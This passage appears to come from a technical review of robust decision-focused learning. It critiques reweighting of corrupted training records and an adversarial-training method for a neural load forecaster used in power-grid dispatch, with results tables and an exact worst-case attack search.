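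Suppose a forecaster correctly prefers route A, at a cost of 10, to route B, at 12. A corrupted record from a similar day lists B's cost as 4. Extra weight on this record would lower the forecast for B and bring the decision closer to a mistake, so the record gets a low score. If the forecaster had wrongly chosen A, the score's sign would be reversed. In that case, the method also limits the search to edges along which the true cost falls. The method averages the scores over the validation examples, gives more weight to records with high scores, and retrains the forecaster.

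Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the costs in 20% of the training records for the shortest-path problem with a linear forecaster, and in 30% for the other two problems. The table gives average regret on clean test data. Every method except training on clean data used both the corrupted records and the clean validation set.

| Training method | Random linear programs | Shortest path | Shortest path, neural network |
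|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.356 | 1.003 | 1.432 |
| Reweighting, one round | 0.353 | 0.983 | 1.396 |
| Reweighting, five rounds | 0.345 | 0.944 | 1.451 |
| Reweighting by influence on SPO+ loss | 0.351 | 0.956 | 1.463 |
| Clean data only | 0.279 | 0.851 | 1.345 |

On the shortest-path problem with a linear forecaster, five rounds of reweighting removed 39% of the extra regret caused by the noise. They removed only about 15% on the random linear programs, and about half when the true relation was curved but the forecaster was still linear. With a neural network, five rounds increased regret overall, probably because the influence formula is only approximate there and the errors accumulate. One round removed about 40% of the extra regret, so a designer would need to test how many rounds to use.

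The size of the validation set also matters. Equal weights worked better when there were very few clean records, because the scores were unreliable. When there were many, it was better to train on the clean records alone.

These experiments test resistance to accidents more than to sabotage. Random noise with a mean of zero makes a linear forecaster less precise, but the effect fades with more records. If an attacker adds 10 to the recorded demand on a random 30% of days, the average forecast is too high by 3 however many records there are. Zhang and colleagues' theory covers errors in a harmful direction, but assumes that whoever causes them does not adapt to the validation set.

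Kinsey's attacker would be harder to stop, since a change that spoils one future decision may leave every validation decision intact. The method would then have no basis for giving the harmful records low scores. It works for accidental corruption because the errors are in stored records, which the designer can compare with clean ones before using the forecaster. Against a deliberate attack, the designer would also need clean records that resemble the attacker's target.

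## Training against both at once: a power-grid experiment

Most of the methods so far train a forecaster against one disturbance at a time. E2E-AT (end-to-end adversarial training) trains one against altered features and uncertain parameters together. Xu and colleagues train for the worst case in both, but assume an attacker only for the features. They tested the method on electricity scheduling and reported results for each disturbance separately.

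### From an expected cost to a worst case

For the unpredicted parameters, the paper starts with an average. Let Cᵢ(θ, x, φ) be the realised cost on training example i when the forecaster receives features x and the unpredicted parameters are φ, and let φ̄ be their nominal values. The first objective is to pick the θ that minimises

α Σᵢ Cᵢ(θ, xᵢ, φ̄) + (1 − α) Σᵢ E( Cᵢ(θ, xᵢ, φ) )

The first sum is the clean cost, the second is the average cost as φ varies, and α sets the balance between them. Xu and colleagues point out that a designer could minimise this by drawing random values of φ during training. They then replace the average with a maximum and add the attack on the features:

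α Σᵢ Cᵢ(θ, xᵢ, φ̄) + (1 − α) Σᵢ max { Cᵢ(θ, xᵢ + δ, φ) : δ ∈ Δ, φ ∈ Φ }

This maximum is at least as large as the average over the set Φ, and letting an attacker also choose δ can only raise the maximum.

But the bound is very loose in the experiment. With random variation of up to 15% in the susceptances, the ordinary forecaster has an average cost of 655.5. Under the most harmful susceptances and features found, its cost is 5,214.4, about eight times as much. Training also relies on projected gradient descent, which can miss the true maximum, so the computed value is not a guaranteed bound.

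The paper's theoretical argument for including the optimiser's parameters is weaker than it looks. It compares training that may pick any feasible decision along with θ to training that must use the decision the optimiser would choose for the forecast. The first gives a lower cost during training but can give a higher cost in use, because the real optimiser may choose a different decision. Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that any mismatch between the optimisers in training and in use deserves attention. However, both of the problems they compare have the same parameters, so the result does not show how much harm a drifting parameter does.

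Research on security-constrained optimal power flow inspired E2E-AT. In that problem, an operator sets the generators so that the grid can survive the failure of up to k components at once. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 100 components can fail in 161,700 different sets of three. Researchers therefore treated the outages as an adversary's moves, used gradients to search for harmful ones, and adjusted the generators in response. They minimised over the generator settings, whereas E2E-AT minimises over the forecaster's parameters θ, so one forecaster has to serve every hour of the year.

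*Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbation that Renders DC-OPF Infeasible* (2025) looks for the smallest change in load that leaves the operator without a feasible plan, rather than the most damaging change within a set limit. In the E2E-AT experiment a feasible plan always exists, because the operator can shed load at a high price.

### The grid and its lines

The test grid is a modified version of a standard 14-bus network. The forecaster is a neural network with three hidden layers of 200, 200 and 100 units. It predicts the load at each bus for one hour, using data from a synthetic model of the Texas grid. Its inputs are six weather measurements at each bus (covering temperature, radiation and wind) and four numbers that encode the hour and the weekday.

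Generators cannot raise their output after dispatch, so redispatch can only shed load or store surplus power. The two problems together have more than 60 variables and 150 constraints.

The susceptances change between dispatch, which uses the nominal values, and redispatch, which must use the altered ones. The changes matter because power divides among parallel lines in proportion to their susceptances.

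For example, suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 50, connect a cheap generator to a city that needs 120 units. The cheap generator costs 1 per unit, a generator in the city costs 2, storage costs 5 and shedding costs 100. With a correct forecast, dispatch takes 100 units from the cheap generator and 20 from the one in the city, at a cost of 140. If one line's susceptance then rises by 15% and the other's falls by 15%, the first line carries 57.5% of the flow and reaches its limit at a total flow of 87 units. The operator has to shed 13 units in the city and store 13 at the cheap generator, which raises the cost to about 1,510.

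A forecast of 133 for the city would have prevented this. Dispatch would have scheduled 33 units locally, enough to cover the shortfall. The cost would then be about 231 whether or not the lines changed, because 13 units go into storage either way. The extra demand has to be forecast in the right place, because adding 13 units to the forecast for a town next to the cheap generator would not help the city.

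Xu and colleagues explain in the appendix that susceptance can change with temperature or when the system operator deliberately alters it with electronic devices. Xu's doctoral thesis, *Blending Data and Model for Robust and Secure Power System Operation* (2024), which includes the E2E-AT work, develops a method of deliberately changing line properties to expose attackers who falsify grid measurements. An operator who changes a line knows its new susceptance, at least approximately, and could give that value to the dispatch program, in which case the variation is not irreducible.

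Temperature may also do less harm than the experiment suggests, because only relative changes in susceptance affect costs in this simplified model of the grid. If every susceptance rises by 15%, the power divides among the lines exactly as before and the costs do not change. Hot weather across a region would probably move many susceptances in the same direction, so treating the changes on each line as independent is pessimistic.

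### Five ways to train the forecaster

The researchers compared ordinary decision-focused training with four kinds of adversarial training. One uses squared error as its training loss, with attacks on the features. The other three use the realised cost, with attacks on the features, the susceptances or both.

The attacker can alter all 84 weather inputs but not the calendar, which an operator can easily check. The weather data are scaled from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.03 means 3% of each measurement's range, or about 1.2 degrees if temperatures vary by 40 degrees over the year. Each susceptance may change by up to 5%, 10% or 15% of its nominal value.

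Each search for an attack takes seven steps, so training would normally require solving the dispatch and redispatch problems eight times per example. To save time, the researchers used a method that updates the attack and the forecaster in the same pass. It repeats each batch seven times and divides the number of passes over the data by seven, so the total amount of computation is the same as for ordinary training. They also had to cap the size of each update, because the cost can change abruptly when a line reaches its limit.

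The table gives average costs for 1,000 randomly chosen hours. For each hour, the researchers ran the attack from three random starting points and kept the worst result.

| Training | Clean cost | Feature attack, up to 0.03 | Susceptance attack, up to 15% | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-focused | 201.6 | 1,792.1 | 3,468.4 | 5,214.4 |
| Squared error, attacked features | 437.0 | 1,125.5 | 3,881.6 | 4,624.0 |
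| Realised cost, attacked features | 239.4 | 1,022.1 | 3,220.6 | 4,507.0 |
| Realised cost, attacked susceptances | 214.0 | 1,434.5 | 453.2 | 1,502.0 |
| Realised cost, both attacked | 274.7 | 1,226.3 | 495.7 | 1,274.0 |
| Realised cost, both attacked, half weight | 239.2 | 977.6 | 508.3 | 1,053.7 |

The limits used in training match those in the column headings. The forecaster in the last row was trained with equal weight on the clean cost and the attacked cost, while the others trained on attacked costs used only the attacked cost. The paper's tables appear to reverse the meaning of α, since they list ordinary training under α = 0, but the formula gives ordinary training when α = 1.

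Training on both disturbances lowers the combined cost from 5,214.4 to 1,274.0, or to 1,053.7 with half weight. Training on squared error does the worst of the protected methods. Its clean cost is more than twice that of ordinary training, and its cost under the susceptance attack is also higher.

The last two rows give reason for some caution about small differences. A forecaster trained only on the combined attack should do better against that attack than one also trained to keep the clean cost low, but it does worse, so training evidently stopped some way short of the best forecaster. The researchers also seem to have measured these costs on the same hours they used for training, so the results may partly reflect memorised examples.

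### Random and worst-case changes in susceptance

No attacker chooses how a line's susceptance ordinarily drifts, so the cost under random changes is more relevant to that drift than the cost under attack. Xu and colleagues measured both costs for the ordinary forecaster and for the forecasters trained on attacked susceptances.

| Training | Clean cost | Random, up to 5% | Random, up to 10% | Random, up to 15% | Worst case, up to 15% |
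|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 201.6 | 267.2 | 396.6 | 655.5 | 3,468.4 |
| Attacks up to 5% | 212.3 | 212.3 | 218.4 | 313.3 | 1,931.3 |
| Attacks up to 15% | 214.0 | 214.0 | 214.0 | 222.9 | 453.2 |
| Attacks up to 15%, half weight | 216.5 | 216.5 | 216.5 | 219.4 | 465.6 |

Training against attacks of up to 15% raises the clean cost by 12.4, or about 6%, but lowers the cost under random changes of up to 15% by 432.6. Even without an attacker, this training therefore lowers the average cost if such random changes affect more than about 3% of hours.

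Several of the random costs equal the clean cost, just as the change did not affect the cost in the two-line example. The forecaster has probably learned to predict extra load where a line might fall short. The paper reports no forecasts that would confirm this, but the idea is compatible with the appendix's explanation that a robust forecaster predicts loads for which changes in susceptance do not push many more constraints to their limits.

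Training for too small a range of changes raises the cost more than training for too large a range. If changes never exceed 5%, training for 15% instead of 5% raises the cost from 212.3 to 214.0. If changes reach 15%, training for 5% instead of 15% raises it from 222.9 to 313.3.

### Does one defence help against the other disturbance?

In the first experiment, training on attacked susceptances also lowered the cost under feature attacks at a limit of 0.03 by 20%, while training on attacked features lowered the cost under susceptance attacks at 15% by only 7%. Xu and colleagues emphasise that training on susceptances could do even better than training on features against the smallest feature attacks. At a limit of 0.01, the cost was 398.8 with the best forecaster trained on susceptances and 438.9 with the best one trained on features.

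The appendix reports a larger experiment with the opposite result. Xu and colleagues used all 8,760 hours of a year, training on 80% and testing on the rest. They also raised the limits on the feature attacks so that both kinds of attack would do similar damage to the ordinary forecaster. The table uses the same limits in training and testing.

| Training | Clean cost | Feature attack, up to 0.04 | Susceptance attack, up to 10% | Both attacks |
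|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision-focused | 220.3 | 2,366.2 | 2,254.5 | 4,287.7 |
| Squared error, attacked features | 462.3 | 1,300.0 | 2,647.1 | 3,414.7 |
| Realised cost, attacked features | 429.1 | 755.7 | 517.3 | 802.2 |
| Realised cost, attacked susceptances | 227.3 | 2,456.0 | 262.7 | 2,483.2 |
| Realised cost, both attacked | 385.4 | 600.0 | 394.0 | 608.8 |
| Realised cost, both attacked, half weight | 293.3 | 961.2 | 456.6 | 1,061.1 |

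Training on attacked features now lowers the cost of susceptance attacks by 77%, but training on susceptances gives practically no protection against feature attacks. Across the six forecasters trained on susceptances with different limits and weights, the cost of the feature attack was between 2% lower and 8% higher than with ordinary training. This experiment is stronger evidence than the first because it tested the forecasters on new hours.

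Spare generation would explain most of this pattern. An attacker who alters the weather data can lower the forecast at any bus, so protecting against this means predicting extra load at many buses. Some of those will be buses where a line might deliver too little power. Protecting against changes in susceptance means predicting extra load at only a few buses, which is cheap but does little against an attack that lowers the forecast elsewhere.

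The other forecasters in the appendix fit this explanation. Among the six that trained on realised costs with attacked features, clean costs ranged from 240.9 to 436.4. Under a 10% susceptance attack, the forecaster with the lowest clean cost had a cost of 2,038.0, and the one with the highest had a cost of 490.7. With one exception, forecasters with higher clean costs did better against that attack. The forecaster with a clean cost of 240.9 gained almost nothing, much like the one in the first experiment, whose clean cost was 239.4.

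A high clean cost does not by itself protect the grid. The forecasters trained on squared error had clean costs between 356.9 and 646.4, but susceptance attacks did more damage to them than to the ordinary forecaster. Squared error penalises a forecast that is too high as much as one that is too low, so this kind of training can make the forecaster less sensitive to the weather without adding spare generation.

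Xu and colleagues instead explain the reversal by the size of the gradients used to update the forecaster. Before adversarial training, the average gradient was about eight times as large under feature attacks as under susceptance attacks. They conjecture that the disturbance with the larger gradient dominates training and that protection against it extends to the other. They suggest setting the limits to make the gradients similar rather than the costs.

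This explanation is hard to reconcile with how the training worked. Each update was limited to 2, while the average gradients for the two disturbances were about 450,000 and 58,000, so a typical update would have been the same size for either one.

They also compared the directions of the two gradients using cosine similarity, where 1 means that the same update lowers both costs as fast as possible. Before adversarial training, the plotted values were all above 0.9. Afterwards, some were as low as about 0.2. Similar directions at the start show that the first updates can help against both disturbances, but training may still produce different forecasters. For example, training on susceptances did not protect against feature attacks on new hours.

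### An exact search for the worst attack

All the costs under attack reported above come from gradient searches, so the true worst cases could be higher. For attacks on the features, Xu and colleagues also built an exact search. They wrote the neural network, dispatch and redispatch as one set of linear constraints with yes-or-no variables, and used a standard solver to maximise the total cost.

Each hidden unit of the network outputs h = max(0, a), where a is a weighted sum of its inputs. If a must lie between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the following constraints with a variable v that is either 0 or 1 have the same effect:

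h ≥ a, h ≥ 0, h ≤ uv, h ≤ a − l(1 − v)

They force h to equal a when v = 1 and zero when v = 0. The method finds l and u by passing the permitted range of the features through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a = 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, then a is between −6 and −1, and the unit must be off.

The optimiser requires a similar step. At the best dispatch, each inequality constraint has some slack s left over and a multiplier λ, which measures how much the cost would fall if the limit were looser. Neither can be negative, and at least one of them must be zero, because loosening a limit that has slack saves nothing. With another yes-or-no variable ψ and a large number M, this condition becomes

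λ ≤ Mψ, s ≤ M(1 − ψ)

These constraints, together with the other conditions for an optimal plan, prevent the attacker from assuming a bad dispatch that the operator would never choose. The attacker can change only the forecast, and the operator still responds with the cheapest plan for that forecast.

The exact search is slow, since the network alone has 500 hidden units. The researchers ran it on 15 random hours with limits of 0.005 and 0.01, for the ordinary forecaster and two forecasters trained on attacked features. The attacks it found were more harmful than those found by 30 steps of projected gradient descent. Training on attacked features also reduced the cost of these exact attacks, so its benefit does not come merely from making the gradient search less effective.

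The researchers fed each attack back into the dispatch and redispatch programs and obtained the same cost. This confirms that the attack works, but it would not reveal a worse attack excluded by the choice of M. M must be at least as large as any slack or multiplier that can occur, and they set it to 100,000 from experience.

The exact search does not work for changes in susceptance because the constraint is no longer linear. The flow on a line is its susceptance multiplied by the difference in voltage angle between its ends, and here both can vary. The worst-case costs for susceptance therefore come only from gradient searches. Xu also says the exact search is too complex to use during training, and lists a faster certified method as future work.

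### The case for one method

Xu and colleagues argue for treating the two disturbances together. An altered feature causes an error in the predicted load, which is one of the optimiser's parameters, so both disturbances affect the cost through the same constraints. Protection against one can also help against the other, and training on both gave the lowest costs under most of the attacks they tried.

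Their other claim, that training on attacked features deals indirectly with uncertainty in the predicted load, is only partly true. Decision-focused training already hedges against ordinary variation in the load. Training on attacked features adds to that margin, but the amount it adds depends on how strongly the forecast responds to the weather, not on how widely the load varies.

Joint training also adds the cost of both kinds of protection when an operator may need only one. In the test on new hours, a forecaster trained only on susceptances had a clean cost of 227.3, compared with 385.4 for one trained on both. The jointly trained forecaster costs 158.1 more in a normal hour and 1,856.0 less in an hour with a feature attack. It is cheaper on average only if feature attacks occur in more than about 8% of hours, or about 4% with half weight.

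An operator might still accept the higher cost to avoid a blackout. But the risk of a blackout is a reason to fear attacks on the weather data, and the operator could accept the cost for that reason without treating uncertain susceptances as an attack.

### The missing comparison

Xu and colleagues describe the ordinary forecaster's costs under random changes as "clearly demonstrating the need for adversarial training". The costs do show a need for some protection, but to show that it has to be adversarial, the researchers would have to compare the adversarially trained forecaster with one trained on the expected cost, the objective they started from.

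Neither the main experiment nor the appendix includes such a forecaster, and Xu and colleagues list no program for training one in the guide to their code. The code has a "random" setting, but it only determines where the search for an attack starts. The thesis does not report the missing comparison either, though Xu proposes future work on combining probabilistic forecasts with optimisation under uncertainty.

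The published results put a rough limit on how much such a forecaster could save. Ordinary training already aims for the lowest cost at nominal susceptances, so 201.6 is a rough minimum for the cost under random changes, unless these changes relieve more congestion than they cause. Under random changes of up to 15%, the two forecasters trained on attacks of that size cost 222.9 and 219.4. They already remove about 95% of the extra cost, so training on the expected cost could save only about another 20 per hour.

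Training on random changes to the susceptances would probably achieve much of the same reduction. In the linear example with a hundred features, random noise barely changed the loss, so training on it had little effect on the forecaster. Here, random changes of up to 15% more than triple the ordinary forecaster's cost, so training on them would push the forecaster strongly towards adding spare generation. It would also be simpler, with no search for the worst susceptances.

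Hartmann and Naghizadeh's comparison of random and worst-case checkpoints cannot settle the question, because their smugglers saw the changes before deciding, while a grid operator has to commit in advance. A direct test on the 14-bus grid would require only one more forecaster, trained on random susceptances and tested on the same new hours.
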